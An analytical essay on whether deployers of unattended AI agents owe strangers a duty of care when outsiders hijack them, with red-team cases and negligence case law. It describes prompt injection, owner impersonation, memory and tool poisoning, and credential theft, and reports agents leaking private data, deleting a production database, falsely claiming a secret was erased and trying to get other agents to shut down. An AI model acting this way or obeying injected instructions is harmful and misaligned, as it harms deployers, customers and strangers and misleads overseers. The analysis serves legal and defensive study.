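# Duties of deployers when third parties exploit unattended autonomous agents

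## How outsiders exploit unattended agents

An AI agent is a software system, built around a language model, that plans and takes actions through tools such as email, a web browser, a command line or a payment account, whereas a chatbot only writes replies. Companies and private users now give agents work in software development, business administration and everyday errands, and many of these agents run unattended for hours or days. Other people can reach them through an inbox, a chat channel or a web page, and some try to use them for their own purposes. It is unsettled how far the person or firm that deployed an agent must go to prevent this. Courts and legislatures have long faced similar questions, such as what a landlord owes to tenants whom intruders attack, what a ferry company owes the state when stowaways hide on board, and what a website owes to the people its users wrong.

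### Agents, deployers and outsiders

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) uses "agent" for a system, powered by a language model, that can plan and act towards a goal over many steps. The definition in *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) also includes limited human oversight.

The deployer is the person or firm that puts an agent to work, sets its permissions and can stop it. Some writers say "owner" or "operator" instead. The provider is the company that supplies the model or the agent product, and a deployer usually has no say in how the provider trained the model. An outsider is a third party who has no authority over the agent but gets it to act for ends the deployer never approved. This unauthorised use is called exploitation. A customer who persuades a sales agent to give a refund that the shop's rules forbid is an outsider, as is a correspondent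 who gets an email agent to forward someone else's emails, even if neither is a professional criminal.

An agent runs unattended when no person reviews its actions before they take effect. OpenClaw, for example, is an open-source program that connects a language model to messaging channels, files and tools. By default, it prompts the agent every 30 minutes to go through a checklist and deal with anything that needs attention, which OpenClaw calls a heartbeat. The deployer can also schedule tasks for fixed times, such as a briefing at seven each morning. Between these runs, the agent keeps its standing credentials, which are the passwords, access tokens and open accounts it can use without asking for them again. On a personal computer, an OpenClaw agent can by default reach every file, credential and service on the machine.

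Unattended operation is a matter of degree. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied ran around the clock, but their scheduled tasks often failed to start, and people prompted most of what the agents did. The deployer's absence still mattered, because an outsider's message is enough to start an agent that answers messages. The deployer also could not count on the agent to ask for help. On a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5, the researchers put the agents' grasp of their own limits at level 2, where a system can finish well-defined sub-tasks but does not reliably recognise when it should hand over to a person. Yet the agents could take level 4 actions, such as installing software and rewriting their own configuration.

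### Routes of exploitation

An outsider can get at an agent in several ways, which differ in how much skill they take and how long their effects last.

- Asking is the simplest. An agent with an open inbox or chat channel takes messages from anyone, and it may carry out a stranger's request much as it would the deployer's.
- Some outsiders pose as the deployer. Agents often infer who is speaking from a displayed name and a manner of writing, and both are easy to copy.
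- Prompt injection hides instructions in material that the agent reads for some other purpose, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. A language model takes in its orders and its reading matter as one stream of text, with no dependable boundary between them. Shapira and colleagues therefore call the weakness a structural feature of these systems and doubt that a patch can remove it.
- Poisoned memory and poisoned add-ons make an attack last. Agents keep notes from one session to the next and load tools written by other people, and an outsider who alters either can steer every later session.
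- Stolen credentials or an exposed control panel give the outsider the deployer's own powers. The outsider then has no need to persuade the model of anything.

Add-ons can put even a careful deployer at risk, as a demonstration from April 2025 shows. According to SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026), the security firm Invariant Labs built a harmless-looking tool that supplied a random fact each day. The tool later changed its own description so that the agent sent the user's WhatsApp history to a number the attacker controlled. The agent sent the messages through the genuine WhatsApp tool, which the user had already approved, so a request for permission gave no protection.

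### *Agents of Chaos*

Shapira and colleagues tried most of these routes on live agents in early 2026 and published the results in February. They set up six OpenClaw agents, each with its own virtual machine, permanent storage, an email account and access to a Discord server. The agents' tool use was unrestricted. Each had a full command line, some with administrator rights, and could rewrite its own operating instructions. Four of them (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Doug and Mira ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks with the agents and were invited to break whatever they could.

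The study describes eleven cases at length, most of them failures, and five attempts that the agents withstood. It uses words such as "refused" and "believed" only for observable output and makes no claim about what goes on inside the system. It is good evidence of what outsiders can do, but it did not try to measure how often attacks succeed, on the ground that one working attack is enough to prove a weakness.

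Much of the trouble came from plain requests. The agents Doug and Mira did most of what non-owners asked, even for people outside the laboratory whom the owner had never mentioned. They listed and moved files, ran commands and fetched material from the internet, none of which benefited the owner. One researcher told Ash that a deadline was urgent and received the senders and subjects of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and then the full text of nine. Jarvis managed a mailbox in which the team had planted a Social Security number, a bank account number and medical details. It refused a direct request for the Social Security number but, when asked for the whole email, sent it unredacted. Doug declined to arrange a meeting between a researcher and Doug's owner, but gave away the owner's private email address while refusing.

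Posing as the owner took more persistence, and several researchers failed before one succeeded. After Ash turned that researcher away, the researcher changed their display name to match the owner's. This failed in the same channel, because Ash compared the account's permanent user number with the owner's. In a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier exchange, it accepted the name as proof of identity. The researcher then got Ash to delete the files that held its memory and tool settings, change its own name and reassign administrative access. After the two weeks ended, another researcher used the same method to report an invented emergency, with a serious accusation against a named person. Ash emailed the accusation to its contacts. It also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, a social network for agents, and failed only because Moltbook had suspended its account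 for an unrelated reason.

The most elaborate case combined prompt injection with poisoned memory. A researcher proposed to Ash that they write a "constitution" for the chat server together. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit the text. The researcher then added holidays, each with its own rules of conduct. On one of them, a "security test day", Ash tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. The researcher also added a list of banned members, which led Ash to remove people from the server. Ash then sent the link to another agent unprompted, which extended the researcher's reach to a second machine.

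Other attacks used up the owner's resources. One researcher told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages, and they did so for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments by which providers measure and bill use. Another researcher asked Doug and Mira to remember every conversation, then sent about ten emails with large attachments, which made the mail server stop working. Neither agent told the owner that storage was running out.

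The owner's absence had its clearest effect in a case of emotional pressure. Ash had published a post that named six researchers without their consent, and one of them demanded amends. For more than an hour, the researcher rejected every offer and demanded more. Ash removed names from its memory, showed what it had changed, agreed to leave the server and stopped answering other users. Then the owner wrote, in one sentence, that the server belonged to Ash and that Ash could eject anyone who wanted it gone, and Ash immediately agreed to stay. If the owner had been away for a weekend, nothing in the set-up would have stopped the exchange before they returned.

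The agents also resisted some attacks. One researcher tried more than 14 ways to make an agent spread hidden instructions to other agents, including encoded text, a photograph of written commands and imitation administrator tags, and the agent rejected them all. An agent refused to forge the sender's address on an email, even when the researcher presented the exercise as harmless. Jarvis, which had disclosed the bank account number, refused to change it in the stored mail. When a researcher emailed Doug and Mira in their owner's name and warned that an impostor had seized the owner's accounts, both refused to cooperate. However, they confirmed their judgement by asking the owner's Discord account, which the warning had called into question. When Doug and Mira received the same request to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied. Doug then warned Mira that the request looked like manipulation,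 and the two agreed on a stricter policy.

Across these cases, the agents seemed better at rejecting requests that looked like attacks than requests that looked like office work. Shapira and colleagues similarly conclude that low-effort social methods may be a more immediate threat to deployed agents than the technical tricks that dominate the research literature. The cases may not reflect current business use, because both models have since had successors and the deployers gave these agents far more freedom than a prudent business would. That freedom is still relevant to deployers' duties, since a duty of prevention would govern how much of it they grant.

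### Project Vend

The researchers in that laboratory were looking for weaknesses, but in Project Vend, customers found them while shopping. Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business in the company's office, and Gardhouse and colleagues describe both rounds of the project. In the first, which Anthropic reported in June 2025, Claude had to choose stock, set prices, manage the inventory and make a profit. It found suppliers for speciality drinks that employees wanted. It also sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and did not detect that people were taking advantage of its pricing. By the end of the month the business had lost money.

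Anthropic repeated the trial with better models and oversight tools, including a second agent acting as chief executive, and reported in December 2025 that results in its own offices had improved a good deal. The same system then ran at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish for the machine. Gardhouse and colleagues put the loss at more than $1,000, while the newspaper reported hundreds of dollars in its headline.

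Customers in Project Vend won concessions by talking to the agent, without breaking into any system. This makes it a useful borderline case, because customers normally ask for discounts, and a shop that lets an agent set prices has authorised some bargaining. Giving away a games console clearly exceeds anything the deployer could have meant to allow, but it is hard to say exactly where the limit lies. The contrast between the two offices also suggests that a deployer who tests an agent among colleagues may learn little about how it will handle a new group of people, although two trials in different surroundings cannot isolate a cause.

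### Findings and attacks in 2026

In 2026 security researchers found ways into agents on several large commercial platforms. The best-documented case concerns Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents on Amazon's cloud platform, AWS. On 8 October the research group Zenity Labs published an attack it named AgentCorruption. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains how the attack worked.

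Zenity's researchers built a simple agent and asked it in chat to fetch the temporary credentials that the platform issues to each agent and send them to the researchers' server. The agent did so. The credentials also worked outside the platform, where they gave whatever access the agent's role permitted. The default role covered every AgentCore agent in the same account and region. An outsider chatting with one public agent could therefore obtain the source code, private conversations, memory and stored access keys of all the others, including agents meant only for internal use.

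The researchers then wrote entries into other agents' long-term memory, telling them to check an address the attacker controlled before every answer and to follow the instructions there. Unlike stolen credentials, which expire within hours, a poisoned memory stays until somebody finds it. Until then, users keep talking to what looks like the company's usual assistant.

Zenity had reported the access to credentials on 25 December 2025 and the over-broad role on 12 January 2026. AWS made the credentials harder to obtain in February, but in April it closed the first report as "informative". On 22 June Zenity found the role unchanged. By 29 September AWS had narrowed it considerably, so that an agent could no longer call other agents, read private conversations or open the store of secrets. AWS denies that there was a vulnerability, and a spokesperson described Zenity's findings as expected and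 documented behaviour. If AWS is right, more of the responsibility falls on its customers, who could have read the documentation and written a narrower role. That would have confined the damage to a single agent, which the default role did not do during those months.

Other researchers have found similar faults. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that AgentCore's starter toolkit creates roles with privileges across a whole AWS account, because its default settings favour quick deployment over minimal permissions. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported flaws in AgentCore's development kit that could let attackers run commands inside an agent's sealed environment and reach credentials. In July, *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that a person with a single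 editing permission on Google's platform could create a rogue agent, and that one compromised agent could take over every other agent in the same project.

A security flaw can become more serious when the deployer chooses to leave an agent unattended. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes research by the firm Manifold Security on Claude for Chrome, an agent that works inside the user's browser. Any other browser extension could trigger the agent's built-in tasks and make it read the user's email, documents and calendar, because the agent checked that a click had occurred but not that a person had made it. Manifold rated the flaw's severity as high, and as critical for users who had turned on "Act without asking" mode, because the agent then read the data silently.

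Researchers carried out all of these attacks as demonstrations. Evidence about real attackers is thinner and comes largely from companies that sell protection. According to SmarterArticles, the security company Check Point recorded a roughly fivefold rise in detections of indirect prompt injection (instructions hidden in material an agent reads) between March and May 2026, to nearly one per cent of all the prompts it observed. This figure covers only attempts that Check Point detected in the traffic it could see. It could rise because of better detection as well as more attacks, and it doesn't show how many attempts succeeded. Check Point also found that attackers now plant malicious configuration files, which agents load and trust in session after session. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools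 for such attacks.

The number of agents open to such attacks is harder to establish. Moltbook gives some idea of scale, with 2.6 million registered agents in its first weeks, according to Shapira and colleagues. Nobody can tell from registrations how many of those agents ran unattended or held anything worth stealing. But an agent on Moltbook reads text from agents run by people its deployer has never met, which is enough to expose it to prompt injection.

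### Misuse and misbehaviour without an outsider

Two other kinds of harm resemble exploitation but call for different rules. One is misuse by the deployer. According to SmarterArticles' summary of Check Point's report, a developer used AI to write VoidLink, an 88,000-line program for controlling hacked computers, in under a week. Here the person directing the AI also wants the harm, so they can be held responsible for their own wrong without a duty to guard against others.

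Agents can also misbehave without any outside influence. A coding agent deleted the production database of the company PocketOS in nine seconds. It had found an access token with far too wide a scope and was following its own mistaken repair plan, according to NHI Mgmt Group's *system prompts are not security controls in ai agent governance*. In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that models under security test had entered the systems of real companies. Those models were pursuing the task their testers had set, and no third party had redirected them. In a mild example from Project Vend, Claude announced, without any influence from customers, that it would deliver products in person in a blue blazer and a red tie. When people pointed out that it was a computer program, it tried to contact Anthropic's security staff.

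A rough test, which sorts most cases but not all, is whether the harm would still have happened without the outsider. In one episode in *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher who was not the owner of an agent called Ash told it a secret by email, then pressed it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After some hesitation, and with the researcher's repeated approval, it wiped its own mail set-up instead and reported that the secret was gone. The message was still in the online mailbox, and the owner had to reinstall everything. The researcher wanted the message deleted, but wiping the mail set-up was the agent's own clumsy way of trying to do that. *Agents of Chaos* lists five parties who might be at fault: the person who asked, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the developers who gave the agent an unrestricted command line, and the provider whose training left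 the model open to such pressure. It does not choose among them.

The distinction between outside exploitation and an agent's own errors matters for deployers because the precautions only partly overlap. A narrow access token would have limited the damage at PocketOS and would also limit what an outsider can do. But checking who is giving the orders does not help when an agent goes wrong by itself.

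### Who bears the harm

The people whom exploitation hurts fall into three groups, and the case for a legal duty differs from one to the next.

The deployer is often the first victim. Ash's owner lost a working email account, the owner of Doug and Mira lost a mail server, and the vending business lost stock and money. Losses like these give deployers a reason to take care even if the law doesn't require it, but only if they know about the risk. Someone who has never heard of prompt injection will not pay to prevent it, and neither Doug nor Mira warned their owner as the storage filled up.

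The next group is the deployer's customers, who have entrusted data, money or decisions to its business. In the AgentCore attack, the private conversations were theirs, and they would have kept consulting an assistant with a poisoned memory. Customers have a contract with the deployer and can take their business elsewhere. But they cannot see the assistant's permissions, so they can hardly reward a deployer for setting them carefully.

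Strangers have few or no dealings with the deployer. They include the person Ash accused by email, the people who received the accusation, and the other owners whose agents Ash tried to shut down. They probably also include people whose messages were in a mailbox that an agent opened to somebody else, since they had written to the mailbox's owner without becoming customers. Strangers agreed to nothing, and many will not know that the agent exists until it harms them. Their losses do not appear in the deployer's accounts, so the deployer has little self-interested reason to prevent them. The outsider who caused the harm may be anonymous or in another country, in which case the deployer may be the only party an injured stranger can find.

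## The duty to guard against other people's wrongdoing

In England, the United States and other common-law countries, a stranger harmed by a hijacked agent would usually have to sue the deployer in negligence. The stranger would need to show the deployer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a kind of harm for which courts award damages. Showing this is harder when the immediate cause of the harm was another person's deliberate act. Judges developed the rules for such cases before AI agents existed, in disputes about escaped prisoners, burnt-out cinemas and stolen cars.

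### The general rule

Nobody has a general duty to protect a stranger from a third person's wrongdoing. A passer-by who could easily stop a theft but doesn't may deserve blame, but owes the owner no duty. The UK Supreme Court applied the same principle to police officers in *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024). The officers attended an accident on black ice, put out a warning sign and swept up the debris, then removed the sign and left. About twenty minutes later, another car skidded on the ice and hit Malcolm Tindall's car, killing both drivers. The court called the officers' failure a serious dereliction of their duty to the public, but held that they owed Tindall no duty of care because they had not knowingly left road users worse off than if they had never come.

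The court distinguished between making matters worse and failing to make them better by comparing what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had never begun the activity. A driver who forgets the handbrake makes matters worse, even though forgetting it is in one sense only an omission, because the car would not have rolled downhill if nobody had driven it there. Under this test, a deployer is in a worse position than a passer-by because nobody could have hijacked the agent if the deployer had not started it. The comparison helps the deployer only where the outsider could have done the same harm without the agent. For example, anyone can email a false accusation, although people may take it more seriously from an account they know.

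Lord Hoffmann gave three reasons for the rule in *Stovin v Wise* (1996), a case about a dangerous road junction that the Court of Appeal revisited in *Rushbond PLC v The JS Design Partnership LLP* (2021). The political reason is that a duty to rescue or protect restricts a person's freedom more than a duty to take care in what they choose to do. The moral reason is that a bystander can fairly ask why they should pay when many other people could also have helped. The economic reason is that an activity should bear its own costs, but a person who does nothing has no activity to charge those costs to. These reasons apply better to bystanders than to deployers. The economic one even favours liability, because a firm that saves wages by running an agent unattended may be making strangers bear part of the cost.

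### Control over the wrongdoer

Courts make an exception for people who have charge of the wrongdoer. The leading case is *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co Ltd* (1970), decided by the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom. In September 1962 three officers were in charge of a party from a borstal, an institution for young offenders, on an island in Poole Harbour. They had orders to keep the trainees under control but went to bed. Seven trainees got away on a yacht, ran it into another, and then boarded and damaged the second yacht. All seven had criminal records, and five had escaped from borstals before. The Lords had to assume that the yacht company could prove these allegations, and on that basis they held that the officers owed it a duty of care. Lord Morris relied mainly on the officers' right to control the trainees.

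A deployer has no comparable power over outsiders, whom it usually cannot identify. It does control the agent, and the claimant in *Tindall* argued that control over any source of danger is enough to create a duty. The UK Supreme Court found no clear authority for such a broad principle, so an injured stranger would do better to argue that the deployer created the danger.

### A special relationship with the victim

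A duty can also arise when the defendant takes on responsibility for the victim's safety, by a promise or by conduct that amounts to one. In *Kent v Griffiths* (2000), a woman having an asthma attack waited for an ambulance because the call handler kept saying it would arrive within minutes. The court held that the ambulance service owed her a duty. In *Michael v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2015), a woman told the police that her former partner was coming to kill her, and he did. The call handler had promised only to pass the call on, and the claim in negligence failed.

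This exception could help a deployer's customers. A company that tells them its assistant will keep their conversations private has arguably accepted responsibility for protecting those conversations. Most strangers harmed by an agent cannot make this argument because the deployer has never communicated with them. In *Tindall*, the claimant could not rely on a promise for the same reason, as the officers had never communicated with Tindall. Landowners' duties to tenants and customers also depend on relationships of this sort.

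### Creating a danger that others exploit

In *Haynes v Harwood* (1935), a driver left a horse-drawn van unattended in a crowded street. A boy threw a stone, the horses bolted, and a police officer was hurt stopping them. The officer won because it was foreseeable that a stone, or any sudden noise or movement, would startle the horses. Lord Goff later called this a classic case of negligently creating a source of danger that other people can be expected to interfere with.

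He did so in *Smith v Littlewoods Organisation Ltd; Maloco v Littlewoods Organisation Ltd* (1987), which the claimants lost in the House of Lords. Littlewoods had bought a cinema in the Scottish town of Dunfermline at the end of May 1976, intending to replace it with a supermarket. Young people broke in, and on 5 July they started a fire that badly damaged a neighbouring café and a church. Some local people had noticed intruders, but nobody had told Littlewoods or the police, so Lord Brandon thought that Littlewoods could not reasonably have foreseen the fire. Lord Griffiths reasoned that only a 24-hour guard would have been likely to stop the vandals, and that requiring one for every empty building would be "an intolerable burden".

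Ignorance of a risk may not always be a defence. Building Law Monthly's *Liability for Acts of a Third Party* describes *Sandhu Menswear v Woolworths* (2006), in which a judge held that a duty could cover a fire started by a third party even though the defendant had received no specific warning and there had been no similar fires in the area. Whether a duty exists depends largely on the circumstances, including what the defendant knew about the risk.

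*Rushbond* concerned another empty cinema, this time in Leeds. An architect borrowed the keys to inspect it, switched off the alarm and left a side door unlocked for about an hour. The owner claimed about £6.5 million, alleging that an intruder got in and later started a fire. The trial judge dismissed the claim on the ground that the architect had merely failed to prevent harm. The Court of Appeal restored it, holding that a duty was at least arguable because the architect had made a secure building insecure in the course of his own activity. It relied on *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), in which a decorator left a client's front door unlocked while he went out for wallpaper and had to pay for what a thief took.

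Both sides in a dispute over an agent could draw on these cases. The claimant could argue that the agent, unlike an idle cinema, is at work, and that the deployer has opened the channels through which strangers reach it. The deployer could respond that *Rushbond* and *Stansbie* concerned harm to the property that the defendant had left insecure. Neighbours who sued the owner of an insecure building, as in *Littlewoods*, have been much less successful, and a stranger harmed by someone else's agent is in some ways like a neighbour.

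### Keys left in the ignition

American courts faced a closer parallel in the decades before engine immobilisers, when thieves could drive off in any unlocked car with the key in it. If the thief then ran somebody over, the victim often sued the owner.

In *Ross v. Hartman* (1943), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., found for the claimant. A driver had left a truck in an alley with the key in the switch, which violated a city traffic ordinance. Within two hours, an unknown person had taken the truck and run over the claimant. The court reasoned that the city meant the ordinance to protect the public from this sort of meddling. It added that liability would make those who create the risk bear its cost and would make the streets safer.

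The Supreme Court of California decided the other way in *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), after a thief took a car from a San Francisco street and hit a motorcyclist. The city had a similar ordinance, but its text ruled out using a violation as evidence in a civil suit. Justice Traynor reasoned that an owner may lend a car to anyone who seems competent without having to guarantee that person's driving, and that leaving a key in the ignition creates less risk than lending the car, because a thief may never come. Even an owner who should have expected a theft had no particular reason to expect the thief to drive badly.

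In the same year, the Supreme Court of Illinois, in *Ney v. Yellow Cab Co.*, left the question to a jury after a thief took an unattended taxi and damaged another vehicle. California's court later allowed liability in special circumstances. In *Hergenrether v. East* (1964), it upheld liability where workers had left a partly loaded two-ton truck overnight in a rough part of town, unlocked and with the key inside.

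Courts disagreed partly about legislation, since a ban on leaving keys in cars made it easier to find the owner careless. They also disagreed about what the owner had to foresee. Theft was easy to foresee, but dangerous driving by the thief was less so, especially hours later and miles away. A similar claim failed in England for a broader reason in *Topp v London Country Bus* (1993). A company had left a minibus unlocked outside a pub with the key in the ignition, and about nine hours later an unidentified driver killed a woman with it. The court held that even if the company had been careless, it was not responsible for a complete stranger's voluntary act. Lord Justice Coulson, who gave the main judgment in *Rushbond*, found *Topp* hard to reconcile with *Haynes v Harwood* and thought it should not stand for any general principle. In his view, the claim failed because nobody could have foreseen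 such bad driving so many hours after the theft.

Traynor's comparison with lending is less persuasive for agents. A car thief wants the car and may never cause an accident. An outsider who hijacks an agent to send a false accusation or empty an account intends the harm, so a deployer who should expect the hijacking should expect the harm too. Surroundings matter for agents as they do for vehicles. An agent with an open public inbox is more like the truck in the rough district than the car in an ordinary street, because anyone in the world can try to hijack it with little effort.

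### Foreseeability and the criminal's own choice

Foreseeability comes up three times in an American negligence case, as Abungu explains in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (2026). For example, a deployer might let an agent read email from anyone and operate a workshop's machinery. An outsider then sends hidden instructions, the agent starts a machine, and a visitor loses a finger.

- Duty is a question for the judge. In most states the judge asks whether the defendant could have foreseen harm, but some ask about this claimant's particular injury and others about a general class of risk. A visitor has a much better chance if the question is whether agents that run machinery can hurt people than if it is whether this email would start this machine.
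- Breach, the failure to take reasonable care, is usually for a jury. Jurors weigh how likely and how serious the foreseeable harm was against the available precautions. They look at the whole range of risks, so two drunk drivers are equally careless even if one hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers.
- Proximate cause, also usually for a jury, limits how far liability extends. The injury must be of the same general nature as the risk that made the conduct careless. A claimant can lose here because the type of injury was unforeseeable, because the harm came about through an unexpected chain of events, or because the claimant was outside the group of people foreseeably at risk.

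Courts in some states, including Arizona and Wisconsin, have stopped considering foreseeability when deciding whether a defendant owed a duty. They think that judges misused it to decide questions of fact that belong to juries.

At the last stage, a criminal's free choice can break the chain of causation between the defendant's carelessness and the harm, which English lawyers call a *novus actus interveniens* (a new intervening act). In *Dorset Yacht*, Lord Reid held that human action breaks the chain unless it was "something very likely to happen". A foreseeable possibility is not enough. He noted that someone who buys a lottery ticket can foresee winning, though a win is not the natural and probable result of buying one. An act that was likely enough does not break the chain, whether it was innocent or criminal. Lord Reid relied on an 1889 Scottish case in which a promoter advertised a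 balloon descent and a crowd trampled a farmer's crops to see it. The farmer had a valid claim against the promoter if the crowd's behaviour was the natural and probable result of the show.

The court in *Stansbie* reasoned that the decorator was careless because a thief might come in, so the thief's arrival could not excuse him. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's influential summary of the case law, takes a similar position.

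The choice between these approaches could decide a case about an agent. Nobody has good figures for how often outsiders hijack agents, so a claimant might struggle to prove that a given attack was very likely. The claimant would find it easier to show that careful deployers limit what strangers can make an agent do because of the risk of hijacking. Under the reasoning in *Stansbie*, that may be enough even if the attack was improbable on any particular day.

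### An employee, a tool or a stolen car

The liability discussed so far rests on the defendant's own carelessness. Under vicarious liability, by contrast, an employer is liable for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer chose, trained and supervised that employee impeccably. *Dorset Yacht* involved both kinds of liability. The Home Office accepted that it would be vicariously liable for any wrong by its officers. The officers did not employ the trainees, so they were answerable only for their own failure to watch them.

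If the law treated a hijacked agent like an employee, the deployer would be liable however careful it had been. Employers are not liable, though, when an employee is pursuing purely private ends. In 2020, the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not vicariously liable for an employee who had published colleagues' payroll data out of a grudge. But a hijacked agent is more like an employee who has been fooled by a fraudster and is still trying to do the job.

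Present law does not support the comparison between AI agents and employees. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) points out that legal agency depends on consent and the threat of penalties. A human agent agrees to act for the principal and under the principal's control, and one who spends $150 on a delivery after being told to spend up to $100 may have to pay the extra $50 personally. Software cannot agree to anything in this sense and has no money to lose. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) adds that the law treats AI as software or property, without legal personhood. Vicarious liability requires an employee who has committed a wrong, and property cannot commit one. A legislature could still make deployers liable as if their agents were employees, but it would have to justify that choice on other grounds.

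If the agent is treated as a tool, the deployer's liability depends on personal fault. Someone who breaks a window with another person's hammer is liable, and the owner is liable only for carelessness in leaving it about. This fits current law, but a hammer, unlike an agent, does nothing by itself. Krook argues that agents have moved from tools to actors, and warns of a "responsibility gap" in which neither user nor developer can predict what an agent will do and nobody answers for the result. Krook lists prompt injection by third parties among the causes. The gap is probably narrower in negligence than in criminal law, Krook's main subject. A defendant can be negligent without having intended or predicted the particular act, as long as harm of that general kind was foreseeable.

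The stolen car is a better analogy for the outsider's role, and it implies a duty that depends on the circumstances, as in the American cases. But a thief takes the car away, while a hijacked agent usually keeps running under the deployer's accounts, where the deployer can still inspect it and shut it down. The horses in *Haynes v Harwood* may be a closer match. They could move by themselves, their driver had left them in a public place, and a stranger set them off just by throwing a stone. On that comparison, the deployer must take reasonable precautions before leaving the agent unattended where strangers can reach it, but is not liable for every hijacking.

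### The argument for a duty to strangers

The case for such a duty can be set out in five premises.

1. A deployer who gives an agent open channels and standing credentials creates a risk to strangers.
2. The deployer profits from the agent.
3. A reasonable deployer can foresee that outsiders will try to hijack agents, even if it cannot foresee the method.
4. The deployer can reduce the risk at a reasonable cost.
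5. Someone who creates a risk for profit, and can foresee and reduce it, owes a duty of reasonable care to the people it endangers.

It follows that deployers owe this duty to strangers whom a hijacked agent might harm.

A critic of the claim that the deployer creates the risk can say that the outsider alone is to blame. The outsider chose to do wrong, the provider built a model that follows strangers' instructions, and the deployer is often a victim too. Lord Reid answered a similar argument in *Dorset Yacht* by saying that the officers would be liable for their own carelessness, not for what the trainees did. One person's guilt does not remove another's. If it did, the decorator in *Stansbie* would have owed nothing. The critic can still fairly complain that, because outsiders are hard to find, a slightly careless deployer may end up paying for the whole of a crime that somebody else planned.

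Profit is the weakest of the premises, because the duty to be careful does not depend on making money. In *Rushbond*, Lord Justice Coulson thought it arguable that even a neighbour who waters someone's plants as a favour must take reasonable care to keep burglars out. Many people who run agents at home also earn nothing from them. Profit is a better argument for strict liability, under which the deployer pays even without fault.

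The objection to foreseeability is that it is too easily established, since anyone with an email account can foresee fraud. In *Littlewoods*, Lord Griffiths compared the claimants' argument to the fable of the prince who lost his kingdom for want of a horseshoe nail, because it strung possibilities together until a fire seemed probable. The evidence on agents is similarly uneven, with many successful demonstrations but few well-documented crimes. But in *Agents of Chaos*, strangers got two agents to do most of what they asked without any technical trick, so a deployer who gives such an agent a public inbox and consequential powers can hardly call a hijacking a remote possibility. A hijacking is harder to foresee when the agent reads only its deployer's own files.

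The provider may be better placed than the deployer to reduce the risk, and no known measure eliminates prompt injection. A person who approved every action might stop most attacks, but the agent would no longer be unattended. Such supervision resembles the 24-hour guard that Lord Griffiths refused to require. These difficulties are a strong objection to a duty to prevent every hijacking, but a much weaker one to a duty of reasonable care, because a deployer can often narrow an agent's permissions with little effort. How much care is reasonable beyond that is a separate question.

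The general principle in the last premise raises the fear of unlimited liability. An agent can contact thousands of people in an hour, and Ash passed its poisoned document to a second agent without being asked. Judges have long worried about this. In 1931, the American judge Benjamin Cardozo warned against exposing careless accountants to claims of indeterminate size from an indeterminate class of people. In *Dorset Yacht*, the Home Office warned that it would have to pay for burglaries by every prisoner on parole. Lord Reid replied that claimants would still have to show an unreasonable decision and a crime that was its natural and probable result. He added that an earlier, well-publicised award against the prison authorities had not led to a series of claims.

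His reassurance applies only partly to agents. Three officers on an island could endanger a few boats, whereas millions of people can now deploy agents that reach anyone online. Courts can already limit such claims by treating financial loss more cautiously than injury or property damage, and Lord Reid himself set economic loss apart. The argument is therefore strongest where a hijacked agent injures someone or damages their property. It is weaker for lost money, leaked emails and damaged reputations, which have been the more common results of hijacking so far. For those harms, claimants may do better under other branches of law, such as data protection and defamation.

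### Abungu's proposal

Abungu wants American courts to relax the foreseeability requirement when an autonomous agent causes personal injury and the victim sues its developer, the company that built it. Developers will often argue that nobody could have predicted what an opaque system did. Abungu replies that the opacity results from their own design choices. They could have used simpler, more transparent methods, such as decision trees, but chose complex neural networks because these perform better. They also chose to let agents act without step-by-step instructions. Abungu argues that it would be unfair for developers to escape liability because of unpredictability they created.

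The proposal covers only the duty stage, and the change it recommends depends on a state's existing approach. States such as Oregon, which in effect presume that harm was foreseeable, need no change. In states such as Iowa and Nebraska, where judges can set aside a presumed duty for policy reasons, they should do so only in extraordinary cases, such as those involving national security. States such as New York, where judges examine the facts closely before recognising a duty, need the largest change. Their courts should treat any personal injury from the "misuse, misalignment, or malfunction" of an agent as foreseeable. Juries would decide breach and proximate cause as they do now.

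Abungu considers an objection drawn from the legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, that liability for unforeseeable harm cannot make anyone more careful because people cannot guard against what they cannot foresee. Abungu answers that foreseeability would still matter at the later stages, that compensation is worthwhile in itself, and that developers might choose more transparent designs. Abungu also responds to the worry that the change would discourage innovation, arguing that it covers only personal injury and that careful developers could still win in court.

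In one of Abungu's examples, an agent that controls a home turns on the stove while the resident is asleep, and something nearby catches fire. To test the proposal on outsiders, suppose the agent did so because a stranger had hidden an instruction in an email, and the injured resident sues the developer in New York. "Misuse" is broad enough to include the stranger's act, so the resident would get past the duty stage, where the claim might otherwise have ended. That is a gain for the resident, because many defendants win before a jury hears any evidence.

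The developer would then argue at the proximate-cause stage that a stranger's crime was an unexpected chain of events. Abungu would leave this stage unchanged, reasoning that juries already treat both sides fairly there. That may be true when an agent malfunctions by itself, but when an outsider is involved, much of the dispute is about whether the outsider's deliberate act broke the chain of causation, and the proposal does not help the victim on that question. A court that wanted to help could adopt the reasoning in *Stansbie* and hold that hijacking cannot excuse a defendant whose fault was failing to guard against it.

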